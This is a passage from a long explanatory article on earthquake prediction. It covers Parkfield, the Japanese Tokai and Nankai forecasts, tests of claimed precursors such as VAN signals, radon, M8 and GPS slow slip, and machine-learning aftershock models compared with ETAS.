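The model in which earthquakes could be early but never late was wrong. Harris and Arrowsmith also reject two simpler models. In the time-predictable model, a fault breaks when it has regained the strain released in its last earthquake, but the fault at Parkfield had regained that strain long before it broke in 2004. In the slip-predictable model, a longer wait produces a larger earthquake, but the 38-year wait ended in another magnitude 6. A nearby earthquake at Coalinga in 1983 may have reduced the stress at Parkfield, but the estimated delay is a few years at most.

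None of this shows that the timing is random. With the 2004 earthquake included, the six intervals average 24.5 years with a standard deviation of about 9, and a random process would produce intervals this regular only about 1.4% of the time. Kagan's point about selection still applies to the first five intervals.

Seismologists also learned much from the experiment about what happens during and after an earthquake. Frequent GPS readings let them separate the sudden slip from the slow slip that followed, which was about as large. The aftershocks of the 1966 and 2004 earthquakes occurred in the same places as the small earthquakes in between, so certain spots on the fault break repeatedly. Shaking varied greatly over short distances, and at one station the peak acceleration exceeded twice that of gravity, which matters to engineers who design buildings near faults.

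The instruments are still producing results. In *Slow slip modulates low-frequency seismicity on the Parkfield segment*, Zali, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026) used deep learning to search strain records from 2009 to 2016 for episodes of slow slip lasting 25 to 100 minutes. They found 92, including 21 that people had missed when searching by eye. Faint, low-frequency earthquakes became more common after these episodes, which links slow slip to earthquakes but does not yet provide a way to forecast a magnitude 6.

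### Tokai and the Nankai Trough

Japan had much more at stake. Great earthquakes repeatedly break the plate boundary along the Nankai Trough, off the country's southwestern coast. The earthquakes of 1944 and 1946 did not break the boundary's eastern end, near Tokai, which had last broken in 1854. Seismologists concluded that this segment was due for an earthquake of about magnitude 8. In 1978 Japan passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act, which assumed that seismologists could detect the earthquake's approach. If instruments showed the fault starting to slip, the prime minister could issue a warning, and officials would stop trains and close schools. According to Langbein, the Tokai monitoring program was the only one that came close to Parkfield's in the density of its instruments.

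According to Scholz, Robert Geller of the University of Tokyo complained that Japan was concentrating all its effort on Tokai and neglecting earthquake engineering and other regions. In 1995 an earthquake at Kobe, well to the west of Tokai, killed more than 6,000 people. Geologists had put the fault responsible on a list of 12 "precautionary" faults in 1981. But such faults break only once in thousands of years, so even a good long-term forecast could not have identified the decade in which the earthquake would happen.

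The magnitude 9.1 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 struck hundreds of kilometers northeast of Tokai. Official forecasters had divided the plate boundary there into segments and expected earthquakes of roughly magnitude 7 to 8, but the rupture broke through several segments at once. Two days earlier a magnitude 7.3 earthquake had struck nearby, but nobody could tell that it was a foreshock.

In 2017 a government panel concluded that seismologists could not predict a great earthquake with the certainty the 1978 system required. The Japan Meteorological Agency replaced its bulletins about a predicted Tokai earthquake with information about the whole Nankai Trough. It now issues an advisory after an earthquake of about magnitude 7 in the area or after unusual slow slip, and a stronger warning if part of the plate boundary breaks in a magnitude 8 earthquake.

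The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first Nankai Trough advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. For a week, it asked people to check their preparations but did not tell them to evacuate. It based the advisory on worldwide records, in which six of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more were followed within a week by a nearby earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more. That is about one in 240, several times the usual weekly chance for the Nankai Trough. The agency was therefore giving a forecast, and did not claim that a great earthquake was coming or that the danger would end with the week. No great earthquake came that week, which was the likely outcome whether or not the stated probability was right. Checking a probability that low would take hundreds of advisories.

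The long-term forecast is also uncertain. For years the Japanese government put the chance of a great Nankai earthquake within 30 years at 70 to 80%, using a version of the time-predictable model that had failed at Parkfield. In 2025 it replaced that figure with two ranges, 60% to more than 90% from a revised version of the model and 20 to 50% from a model based only on the dates of past earthquakes. Both models use a record of only a few great earthquakes. *Japan’s deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes a seabed study which found that the locked part of the fault is much less fixed than scientists had believed.

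## Claimed earthquake precursors and how they fared under test

The Parkfield instruments recorded no warning, but that was one earthquake on one fault. Researchers elsewhere have reported warning signs in electric currents, radon gas, patterns of small earthquakes and slow movements of the ground. To support a prediction, a sign must be what the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting calls a diagnostic precursor, a signal that indicates an earthquake's location, time and size with high probability. A signal that often appears when no earthquake follows is not diagnostic, even if it comes from the fault.

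### Electrical signals in Greece

In the early 1980s three Greek physicists, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, began predicting earthquakes from small voltages between electrodes buried in the ground. Their method is known as VAN, after their initials. They proposed that rock emits a current shortly before it breaks, because defects in its crystals carry electric charges that line up when the stress reaches a critical level.

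Their claims changed over the years, and Robert Geller, the critic of Japan's Tokai program, listed some of the changes in an essay that the Seismological Society of America (1997) reprinted. In 1981 Varotsos claimed to detect signals a few minutes before every earthquake of magnitude 2.6 or more within 80 kilometers of the observatory. By the mid-1990s the claim covered only earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more, and the lead time had grown to one or two months. Longer windows make success by chance much more likely. If an earthquake large and close enough to count as a hit happens once every 100 days on average, a prediction with an 11-day window comes true by chance about 10% of the time, and one with a 60-day window about 45% of the time.

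In 1996 the journal *Geophysical Research Letters* devoted an issue to VAN. The contributors disagreed about which predictions had succeeded and what baseline VAN had to beat. Aceves, Park and Strauss found that it did better than random guesses drawn from the historical catalog. But earthquakes cluster, so anyone who tends to issue predictions soon after an earthquake will beat random guesses without measuring any voltages. Mulargia and Gasperini had found signs of this in 1992 in the VAN predictions for 1987 to 1989. They attributed the successes to chance, but found that after large earthquakes VAN predicted others of similar place and size more often than chance would explain, so the predictions were tracking past earthquakes.

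Electrical measurements also pick up a lot of human activity. *Assessment of a claimed ultra-low frequency electromagnetic (ULFEM) earthquake precursor* re-examined magnetic pulses that researchers had linked to an earthquake at Alum Rock, California. The number of pulses depended on arbitrary detection thresholds and was highest when people are most active. It did not rise in the same way before another Alum Rock earthquake in 2010.

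### Radon and the L'Aquila earthquake

Radon is a radioactive gas that forms when radioactive elements in the ground decay, and more of it may escape if rising stress opens small cracks in rock. The idea has some physical basis. IRSN's *Can radon gas measurements be used to predict earthquakes?* (2009) describes the French institute's research on how mechanical stress affects radon underground. Seismologists became interested after reports of high radon in well water before the 1966 Tashkent earthquake. In *Did scientist foresee the Italy quake?*, the USGS seismologist Susan Hough told the Los Angeles Times that the interest "deflated" when places with radon signals had no earthquakes and earthquakes struck elsewhere.

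In January 2009 small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at the nearby Gran Sasso laboratory, had built radon detectors at his own expense and began issuing warnings. In late March he told the mayor of Sulmona, about 30 miles from L'Aquila, that an earthquake would strike within 6 to 24 hours. None did, and the authorities obtained an injunction to stop the warnings. According to Physics World, Giuliani became convinced on 5 April that a large earthquake was coming within a day, and telephoned friends and colleagues. At 3:32 the next morning a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck L'Aquila and killed more than 300 people.

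The international commission later interviewed Giuliani. It counted at least two false alarms, on 17 February and 30 March, and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction. The private calls may show real concern, but hundreds of small earthquakes had already made many people in the region anxious. Giuliani later wrote that radon counts had risen several hours to two days before the major earthquakes of the sequence, and recommended similar measurements elsewhere to check this.

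A proper check would define a "rise" in advance and count the rises that no earthquake followed. There are many of these, because radon levels in air and soil also change with rain and air pressure. John Rundle of the University of California told Scientific American (*Did a Technician Accurately Forecast the L'Aquila Earthquake*) that frequent releases of the gas cause far too many false alarms. Cigolini (2014) compared the L'Aquila sequence with low-energy signals from a neutrino detector that might also have responded to radon, and found that peaks in the signals did not correlate with the earthquakes.

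The small earthquakes were better evidence than the radon, but still weak. The largest before the final night had a magnitude of 4.1. The calculation used for the Haicheng shocks gives a chance of about one in 3,000 (0.05 × 10^−2.2) that a magnitude 6.3 earthquake would follow. Italy's national risk commission met on 31 March and concluded that there was no reason to treat such a sequence as a sure precursor.

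That conclusion was correct, but it did not mean people were safe. A senior civil protection official told a television reporter that the small shocks were a good sign because they were releasing energy. In fact, they had slightly raised the probability of a large earthquake. In 2012 a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter for giving false reassurance, not for failing to predict the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence.

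### The M8 algorithm

The Russian geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok and his colleagues looked for warning signs in ordinary earthquake catalogs. Keilis-Borok (2002), in *Earthquake Prediction*, argues that a whole network of faults generates a large earthquake, so the signs should appear across a region many times longer than the coming rupture. Smaller earthquakes there should become more frequent and more tightly clustered. He lists several processes that might cause this, such as fluids spreading along faults and weakening them.

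The group's M8 algorithm searches for these changes. To predict earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, it divides the world's main earthquake zones into overlapping circles about 1,330 kilometers across. It calculates seven measures of recent activity in each circle and declares a five-year alarm when nearly all of them are unusually high. City officials could not evacuate anyone based on a five-year alarm covering about 1.4 million square kilometers, but Keilis-Borok argues that even an imprecise prediction can justify cheaper preparations.

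M8 was tested much better than VAN or radon. Its developers published the full rules, agreed on a test with scientists at the USGS, and began issuing predictions in 1992. They scored the results with an error diagram, which plots the share of earthquakes that the alarms missed against the share of space and time that the alarms covered. Random alarms that cover 36% of the space and time will, on average, miss 64% of the earthquakes. An algorithm has skill if it misses clearly fewer than that.

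Kossobokov and colleagues reported the first results in 1999. Five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more had struck around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, and all five fell inside alarms. The alarms covered 36% of space and time, so the probability of this happening by chance is 0.6% (0.36^5). The result for magnitude 7.5 and above was weaker. Alarms covering 40% of space and time included 10 of 19 earthquakes, and random alarms would do at least that well about 19% of the time.

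In calculating these shares, the developers gave more weight to places with more earthquakes, so M8 earned no credit just for putting its alarms in active regions. But they assumed the risk in each place was constant over time. Because earthquakes cluster in time, a simpler rule that declared an alarm wherever activity had recently increased might also have done well. Molchan and Romashkova reviewed the results for 1985 to 2009 and thought M8 probably had some skill, but their estimates of its significance were unstable because there were so few great earthquakes.

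Alarms that covered 36% of the weighted space and time would provide little information even if every great earthquake fell inside them, because an alarm would multiply the usual probability by only 2.8 (1/0.36). The group also tried for more precision with a newer algorithm. In early 2004 the group predicted that an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.4 would strike a large area of the southern California desert by 5 September, but none did.

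### Accelerating seismicity

A related hypothesis holds that moderate earthquakes become more and more frequent as a region approaches a large one, much as cracking speeds up in a beam that is about to break. Researchers usually add up the square roots of the earthquakes' energies and fit the running total ε(t) with a curve:

ε(t) = A + B(t_f − t)^m,

where t_f is the time of the large earthquake, B is negative, and m is below 1, so the total climbs ever more steeply as t_f approaches. In 1998 Bowman and colleagues found such a curve before every earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more on the San Andreas system since 1950. They ran the same procedure on random artificial catalogs and concluded, with 99.5% confidence, that chance could not explain the result.

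For each earthquake, however, Bowman's group had searched for the circle in which the acceleration was clearest. Charles Richter, who devised the first magnitude scale, warned in a 1964 passage quoted in Geller's essay that someone working after an earthquake can almost always choose an area that gives the expected result. Bowman's group allowed for the search by repeating it on the artificial catalogs, but the earthquakes in those catalogs were independent of one another, unlike real ones.

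Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael tested the hypothesis again in 2008, with data from California, Nevada and Sumatra. They ran the same search on artificial catalogs that included ordinary clustering but no built-in acceleration, and found acceleration about as strong as in the real data. By adjusting the area and the time period, they could also find a slowdown before the same large earthquakes. A search that can find both patterns before the same earthquakes provides little evidence about how earthquakes begin. The 99.5% figure was correct, but it came from the wrong comparison, between the real Earth and one in which earthquakes never trigger others.

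### Slow slip two hours before large earthquakes

In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* that faults may begin to slip slowly about two hours before large earthquakes. GPS stations are too noisy to show such slip before a single earthquake, so they combined 3,026 recordings from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station they calculated the direction and relative size of the movement that slip at the earthquake's starting point would cause. They then measured how well the real movement agreed with it and added up the results:

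S(t) = Σ u(t) · g / σ²,

where u is the recorded movement, g is the expected movement and σ is the noise at the station. Random noise should mostly cancel. The sum wandered for 46 hours and then rose. The final average was 1.82 times the highest value of the previous 46 hours, and the implied slip was equivalent to a magnitude 6.3 earthquake. They repeated the procedure on 100,000 sets of recordings from random times and found a comparable rise in only 0.03% of them.

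Within days two other geologists, Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, reanalyzed the published data. GPS stations in the same region share errors, such as those from satellite orbits and the atmosphere, which do not cancel when the stations' records are added together. The two-hour signal disappeared when Bradley and Hubbard removed the noise common to each network, as described in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* (Owen, 2023).

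In *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, Bletery and Nocquet (2024) confirmed this. For the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations, they subtracted the average movement of stations more than 200 kilometers away, and the rise disappeared. That average alone produced a similar rise. They cautioned that the filter might also be removing real slip, since slip moves distant stations slightly too. With some stretches of real noise, the filter did remove an artificial slip signal they had added, but it generally made the signal easier to see.

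Their other tests gave mixed results. The rise was strongest when they assumed the correct locations and nearly correct slip directions, which favors a real signal. But when they shuffled the expected movements among the stations that recorded each earthquake, 6.5% of the shuffles gave a rise at least as strong, which is much weaker evidence than 0.03%. Even a typical shuffle gave a fairly large rise, which suggested to them that shared noise caused a significant part of the signal. Removing the three most heavily weighted earthquakes also weakened the signal considerably.

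The 0.03% figure depended on the height of the final rise and on how long the average had climbed without a break. Both measures used an averaging window of 1 hour 50 minutes, which Bletery and Nocquet acknowledge was arbitrary. When they added 19 more earthquakes, the height increased from 1.82 to 2.1, but the unbroken climb became much shorter, and they now consider that measure less useful. They also withdrew a claim that a regular oscillation before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake was a possible precursor. They still consider slow slip plausible and have published their code so that others can test it.

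A false signal can look convincing. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, applied the method to the magnitude 7.8 Kahramanmaraş earthquake, which struck Turkey in 2023. They found an accelerating signal equivalent to a magnitude 7.0 earthquake. It was strongest at the correct location and remained after they removed shared noise, and none of 192 imaginary earthquakes at other times gave a comparable result. But the GPS software had processed each calendar day separately, which left a jump at midnight Universal Time, 77 minutes before the earthquake. When Wang and colleagues processed the days continuously, the signal disappeared. Comparison with random times shows how rarely chance produces such a signal, but it does little to rule out a processing error that happens to fall just before the earthquake.

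The claimed slip is also large compared with the limits that instruments close to faults have put on slip before earthquakes. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake has about 9% of the seismic moment of a magnitude 7. At Parkfield and L'Aquila, the limits were a few millionths of the main shock's moment or less. Neither fault slipped beforehand as much, relative to its main shock, as the GPS average implies, although slip before only some of the 90 earthquakes could have produced that average.

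Even a real signal of this kind would not yet allow anyone to predict an earthquake. The seismologist Lucy Jones told Scientific American (*Subtle Movements That Precede Earthquakes Raise Questions about Predicting Disaster*) that the analysis "requires knowing the main shock," because researchers align all the recordings using a time and place they already know. Bletery estimated that detecting the slip on one fault would take sensors at least 100 times more sensitive than today's. Researchers would then have to find out how often the same slip occurs without an earthquake following.

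### Geller's argument and the replies

Geller thought that these failures shared a physical cause as well as a statistical one. In *Earthquakes cannot be predicted* (1997), Geller, Jackson and colleagues defended the hypothesis that large earthquakes start like small ones. In their view, whether a small one grows depends on details of the Earth's interior too fine to measure. Geller added in his essay that these details extend over a large volume, not only along the fault.

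Kagan (1997), in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?*, supports the argument by observing that small earthquakes happen throughout every seismic zone. The conditions for starting an earthquake must therefore exist almost everywhere, and a large one probably needs no preparatory stage. Kagan thought that clustering and how fast strain builds up could still be used to forecast how often earthquakes will occur.

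Christopher Scholz, who had helped develop a theory of precursors in the 1970s, disagreed. According to that theory, rock under stress swells as it cracks and water then flows into the cracks, which should change the speed of seismic waves before an earthquake. Tests in California found no such change, but Scholz thought the researchers had been halfhearted and had given up too soon. He had no doubt that many earthquakes have real precursors, and blamed the lack of progress mainly on poor observations. He cited the many precursors that researchers reported after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, but those reports were retrospective and so have the same weakness as the radon and VAN claims.

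In 1999 *Nature* held an online debate on whether reliable prediction of individual earthquakes was a realistic goal. Scholz objected to the physics of Geller's argument because a fault that has just broken needs time to regain its stress. The international commission later made much the same objection. It is a good reply to the claim that large earthquakes are equally likely at all times, but a weaker one to the claim about precursors, because a fault could take centuries to regain its stress and then break without any further warning.

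Keilis-Borok conceded to Geller that nobody can predict a complex system exactly, but maintained that its average behavior over large areas and long periods can still be predictable. M8's results give this some support, though only for alarms that last years. By the end of the *Nature* debate, there was little support for anything more precise. Ian Main, who moderated the debate, concluded that predicting an individual earthquake precisely enough to plan an evacuation was not a realistic goal.

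The international commission reached a similar conclusion in 2011. It reviewed radon, groundwater, electromagnetic signals, animal behavior, changes in seismic waves and patterns of small earthquakes, and found that the search for diagnostic precursors had not produced a successful short-term prediction scheme. It recommended that governments publish probabilities instead. Crampin objected in *Comment on the report 'Operational earthquake forecasting'* (2012) that the commission had assumed no reliable method existed. His method tracks how cracks in stressed rock affect seismic waves, and his team had used it to warn of a magnitude 5 earthquake in Iceland in 1998, days before it struck. As with Haicheng, one success is hard to interpret without a full record of warnings.

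### Whether any precursor could exist

The commission concluded that nobody had found a reliable precursor. Geller and Kagan made the stronger claim that probably none exists. Failed tests support the stronger claim only to the extent that they would have detected a precursor if there were one. For example, showing that VAN's successes were due to chance provides almost no evidence about slow slip ten kilometers underground.

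The strain measurements at Parkfield and L'Aquila are more relevant, but they cover only two faults. Seismograms give more general evidence. In 2019 the seismologist Satoshi Ide compared large and small earthquakes that had started in nearly the same places off northeastern Japan, and found many pairs whose first waves were almost identical. If large and small earthquakes can start the same way, their size must often depend on what happens after they start. ETAS is consistent with this, since it reproduces many of the patterns in real catalogs without treating foreshocks as different from other earthquakes.

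Other evidence suggests that faults sometimes undergo a preparatory process before an earthquake. Slow slip occurs in laboratory experiments, for example, although Bletery and Nocquet note that it lasts only about a microsecond there and in simple models. It could last much longer on a real, uneven fault, but nobody knows how much longer. Researchers have also observed slow slip before several large earthquakes. Similar slip often occurs with no large earthquake afterward, so it may raise the probability of an earthquake without being a reliable sign of one.

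The magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake in California in 2019 provides a further hint. Beaucé and colleagues, in a study summarized by Eos, detected 191,000 small earthquakes in the decade before it and compared their timing with the slight stresses that tides produce in rock. The two were significantly correlated only in the last few years before the large earthquake. A fault close to failure might well become more sensitive to small stresses. However, this was a retrospective study of one earthquake, and at best such a signal would warn of an earthquake sometime in the next few years.

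Rundle and colleagues say it is unclear whether precise prediction is possible, and that some proposed precursors may have been real in particular cases. Paul Segall, a geophysicist at Stanford University, told Owen that detecting precursors will be hard, if not impossible, without precise instruments very near the place where an earthquake starts. Many of the faults that produce the largest earthquakes lie under the sea, where no GPS stations operate continuously.

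## Machine learning and earthquake forecasting

Seismologists have not found precursors that reliably predict earthquakes in the short term, but they can forecast aftershocks with skill. In the past decade, researchers have applied machine learning to both aftershock forecasting and the older search for precursors. They have far more data and computing power than seismologists had in the 1990s, so their results show how much those resources help. The benchmark for their forecasts is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, a standard statistical model of how earthquakes trigger other earthquakes.

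### The ETAS model

The earlier formula for ETAS covers only the timing of earthquakes. The full version, as Stockman, Lawson and Werner explain in *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), also covers their locations. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t and place x is

λ(t, x) = μ + Σ [k e^(a(mᵢ − M_c))] × [e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ) / (t − tᵢ + c)^(1+ω)] × [1 / (rᵢ² + d e^(γ(mᵢ − M_c)))^(1+ρ)].

As before, μ is the background rate and the sum runs over all past earthquakes. Each has a magnitude mᵢ, a time tᵢ and a distance rᵢ from x, and M_c is the smallest magnitude that the catalog records completely. The first bracket gives larger earthquakes more aftershocks. The second makes the rate fall roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, a pattern that the Japanese seismologist Omori described in 1894. The constant c keeps the rate finite immediately after an earthquake, and τ cuts it off after a long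 time. The third bracket places most aftershocks close to the earlier earthquake, equally in all directions, and spreads them over a wider area if that earthquake was large.

Seismologists fit nine numbers, μ and the eight constants in the brackets, to a region's catalog. ETAS draws the magnitude of each new earthquake at random from the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become ten times less frequent with each unit increase in magnitude.

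Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, lists values fitted to the Salton Sea region of southern California, with M_c = 1. Suppose a magnitude 5 earthquake strikes there. Added up over all distances, the formula gives the number of direct aftershocks per day, t days later, as about

1.45 / (t + 0.0014)^1.035.

That comes to about 1.6 an hour after one hour, 1.4 a day after one day, and one a week after ten days. About 11 aftershocks occur in the first day. With the fitted values, about one in 1,100 of the region's earthquakes above magnitude 1 reaches magnitude 5, so there is about a 1% chance that one of the 11 will be as large as the first earthquake.

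Each aftershock can also trigger more. The fitted background rate for the whole region, about 90 kilometers on a side, is one earthquake every four days. The catalog averages about 12 a day, so in the model, earlier earthquakes trigger nearly all of them.

### How seismologists test forecasts

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) runs shared tests of earthquake forecasts around the world. In its fully prospective experiments, all models forecast earthquakes in the same region and are scored by the same rules, so researchers cannot make the kind of choices that made accelerating seismicity look convincing.

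For a daily forecast, a model simulates the next 24 hours 10,000 times. Testers compare the number, locations and magnitudes of the real earthquakes with those in the simulations, and reject that day's forecast if the real values would be too unusual under the model. The usual threshold is 5%, so a perfect model would pass on about 95% of days. When Stockman and colleagues applied this procedure to past earthquakes across California, ETAS passed the number test on 95.8% of days and the location test on 92.0%. Because a vague forecast can pass too, seismologists also compare models by information gain.

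ETAS has performed consistently well in CSEP's experiments. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted it for their forecasts.

### Early successes and their baselines

When a fault slips, it raises the stress on some of the surrounding rock and lowers it elsewhere. In 2018 DeVries and colleagues trained a deep neural network to forecast where aftershocks would occur from these stress changes. It did better than the classical rule, which predicts aftershocks where the Coulomb stress, a particular combination of stresses, has increased. Zhu recounts that a year later Mignan and Broccardo matched the network's accuracy with a model that had only two parameters. The network had found a real pattern, but a much simpler model could describe it, and the network had seemed better largely because it was compared with a weak rule.

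Machine learning has worked better on laboratory earthquakes, in which researchers press blocks of rock together and force them to slide. In 2017 Rouet-Leduc and colleagues used the sounds a laboratory fault made to predict when it would fail. Kyoto University's *Can AI help us predict earthquakes?* (2025) describes similar success on laboratory faults about a meter in size, where an algorithm detected subtle changes before the rupture.

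Earthquakes on real faults are much harder to predict than those in the laboratory. Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues point out in *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization of earthquake catalog* that the most successful laboratory predictions came from simple, smooth faults with plenty of sensors. In the field, instruments are farther from the fault, and researchers know little about its roughness, materials or fluids. A laboratory fault can also slip many times while instruments record it, but few natural faults have done so. Researchers have used the laboratory approach to track slow slip in the Pacific Northwest and the movement of a fault at Kīlauea in Hawaii, but those models estimate what the fault is doing now and don't predict when it will break.

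In 2023 a group at the University of Texas at Austin announced that its algorithm had issued weekly forecasts during a 30-week trial in China and finished first in a competition with about 600 entries. According to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials*, the algorithm correctly predicted 14 earthquakes, missed one and gave eight false alarms. Sergey Fomel, a member of the team, said the result showed that the problem was "solvable in principle."

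The trial was prospective, so it is better evidence than most claims of this kind have. But the announcement said the algorithm predicted 70% of earthquakes, which does not match these counts. The algorithm predicted 14 of 15 earthquakes (93%), and 14 of its 22 alarms were right (64%). If each week had at most one forecast and one earthquake, then seven weeks had neither an earthquake nor an alarm. Counting those, the algorithm was right in 21 of 30 weeks, or 70%, which is probably where the figure came from.

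On the same assumption, half of the weeks had an earthquake. Someone who raised an alarm every week would have caught all 15 earthquakes and been right half the time. Random alarms in 22 of the 30 weeks would catch 11 on average, and 14 or more about 1.8% of the time. This looks significant for a single entry, but if 600 entries had each raised 22 random alarms, about ten would have done as well on timing.

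The winning algorithm also had to get the place and size right, so luck is a less likely explanation. However, a hit could be about 200 miles from the predicted location, and a circle of that radius covers more area than Italy. A forecaster who always named the most active part of the region might have scored many hits. The announcement doesn't give the minimum magnitude that counted or the usual rate of such earthquakes, so nobody can calculate the algorithm's skill from it. A comparison with ETAS on the same weeks would be more informative than the hit rate. In *Forecasting Earthquakes With AI* (2024), the school said it was still unknown whether the approach would work elsewhere.

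### Detecting earthquakes and forecasting them

Machine learning has been far more successful at detecting earthquakes that have already happened than at forecasting new ones. Older detection software looked for a sudden jump in the strength of the signal, so it missed many small earthquakes hidden in the noise. Neural networks learn from millions of seismograms that people have labeled. Zhu writes that these networks now identify earthquakes about as reliably as a human analyst, and that the resulting catalogs contain up to ten times as many earthquakes. These catalogs show the shapes of active faults, and the movement of fluids through them, in much finer detail.

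Detection is easier than forecasting because once an earthquake's waves reach the sensor, they are in the recording. A better algorithm may be able to separate them from the noise, and an analyst can check the result. A forecasting algorithm has to find information about an earthquake that has not happened, and the recording may contain very little. The forecasting algorithm also has fewer examples to learn from, because large earthquakes are rare.

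Many seismologists hoped that detecting more small earthquakes would improve forecasts, since these earthquakes show where a fault is active and can trigger larger ones. So far, adding them to standard statistical models has brought only limited gains. One such model, ETAS, has a fixed form, so it may be unable to use much of the extra detail. A neural network that learns its own rules from the data might do better.

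### Neural networks against ETAS

A neural point process forecasts earthquakes one after another, as ETAS does, but uses a neural network to learn how past earthquakes affect the rate of future ones. Several groups had reported good results with such models on a catalog from Japan. Stockman and colleagues found serious problems with that test. Its designers had removed the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 and its aftershocks as outliers. They had also alternated periods of training and test data, so a model could learn from the aftershocks of an earthquake it would later be tested on. Nobody had compared the models with a full version of ETAS.

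Their own benchmark uses several California catalogs covering 1971 to 2021, with the test period always after the training period. None of the five neural models they tried outperformed ETAS. Some came close on timing, but all did worse on location. Only two of the five could generate simulations fast enough for the CSEP procedure. On the southern California catalog, ETAS passed the daily test of earthquake counts on 92.6% of days, against 69.6% and 27.4% for those two models.

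This is weak evidence of a ceiling, because the neural models left out things that seismologists already knew mattered. None used the magnitudes of past earthquakes to work out how many aftershocks to expect. Some considered only the last 20 earthquakes, while ETAS uses the whole catalog. The neural models did worst after large earthquakes, where both omissions matter most. In quiet periods they sometimes beat ETAS, which assumes a constant background rate, so some improvement on ETAS is possible.

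In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by giving a neural network the output of ETAS as one of its inputs. Their model, Fusion, forecasts the time and magnitude of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, but not their location. On the two largest of the same California catalogs, its timing forecasts gave the earthquakes that happened about 6% and 18% more probability on average than ETAS did (gains of 0.06 and 0.17 natural-log units per earthquake).

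On three smaller catalogs, the gains were between 1.7 and 3.5 units, which would be enormous if they reflected real skill. But the comparison was uneven, because Fusion used earthquakes down to magnitude 0.6 in one catalog, while ETAS used only those of magnitude 3 or more. When both used the magnitude 3 cutoff, Fusion scored below ETAS on the two largest catalogs, though by less than the variation between training runs. Fusion kept a large lead on the smaller catalogs, so the cutoff doesn't fully explain the gains, but ETAS may have fitted those catalogs badly. Stockman and colleagues had found no such gap when ETAS used the small earthquakes too.

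Fusion's magnitude forecasts were no better overall than the Gutenberg–Richter law, and adding the recent history of earthquakes to this part of the model generally made it worse. Recent earthquakes therefore helped forecast when the next one would come but not how large it would be, which is consistent with large earthquakes starting like small ones. However, the catalog Fusion used records only times and magnitudes, and other measurements might contain information about size.

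Zhu's model, QuakeGen, is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture. Each run produces maps of one possible future, showing the number of earthquakes in each small area and the size of the largest. The forecast is the average of many runs.

Zhu trained QuakeGen on 2,046 earthquake sequences from 1990 to 2023 and tested it on 80 from 2024 and 2025. QuakeGen received the month of activity before each main shock and the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks. Zhu compared it with the Reasenberg–Jones model, which the USGS uses for public aftershock forecasts. That model calculates the rate of aftershocks from the main shock's size and the time since it struck. With its standard values for southern California, it forecasts about three aftershocks of magnitude 5 or more in the first week after a magnitude 7 earthquake,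 with a 3% chance that one will reach magnitude 7.

QuakeGen forecast locations much better than the USGS model. For the first three hours, its median information gain over a forecast that spread earthquakes evenly was 3.65 natural-log units, against 2.23 for the USGS model. That difference corresponds to about four times the probability in the places where aftershocks occurred. Over 30 days, it was about twice the probability. Aftershocks tend to line up along the broken fault, and QuakeGen could infer the fault's direction from the first few, while the USGS model spread its forecast in a broad circle. After the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan, for example, the aftershocks stretched about 150 kilometers from southwest to northeast.

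The test was not fully realistic, because Zhu kept only sequences with at least 100 aftershocks and used the largest earthquake within an eight-day window as the main shock. In the first two hours, a forecaster would not know how many aftershocks would follow or whether a larger earthquake was coming. QuakeGen also forecast too few aftershocks for the largest earthquake in the test, a magnitude 8.8 off Kamchatka. It had few earthquakes of that size to learn from, and more computing power would not add to that data.

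The advantage was much smaller against ETAS. In daily forecasts for two parts of southern California, QuakeGen gave the locations of earthquakes about 19% more probability than ETAS did one day ahead and 36% more a week ahead (gains of 0.17 and 0.31 natural-log units per earthquake). This may overstate the improvement, because the version of ETAS used here counted aftershocks of earthquakes that had already happened, but not of those that would occur during the forecast. As a result, it predicted only 63% of the typical observed number of earthquakes over a week. When Zhu included the missing aftershocks by simulating the full cascade for eight other sequences, QuakeGen matched ETAS but did not clearly beat it.

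A 36% improvement would turn a 1% chance of an earthquake into about 1.4%. That could help emergency services decide where to inspect buildings first, but it would not justify evacuating a city. Most of the earthquakes in these tests were small, so the same improvement might not apply to damaging ones.

### New searches for warning signs

Other researchers have used machine learning to look for signs of large earthquakes before any main shock. *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* (Nanjo, Yazbeck and colleagues, 2026) used data up to October 2026. Its warning indicator is a running average of the monthly number of small earthquakes. The indicator signals more danger in quiet months, because large earthquakes in California had tended to follow them.

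Off northern Japan, the indicator tended to signal more danger in the year before an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more than at other times. But 51% of months were followed by such an earthquake within a year, so a permanent alarm would have been right about half the time. The researchers also combined 101 versions of the indicator, giving more weight to those that had worked best on the same earthquakes they used to score the combination. The combination did better than random numbers, but the random numbers had not been tuned to those earthquakes. A fairer test would fix the weights now and score the combination on future earthquakes.

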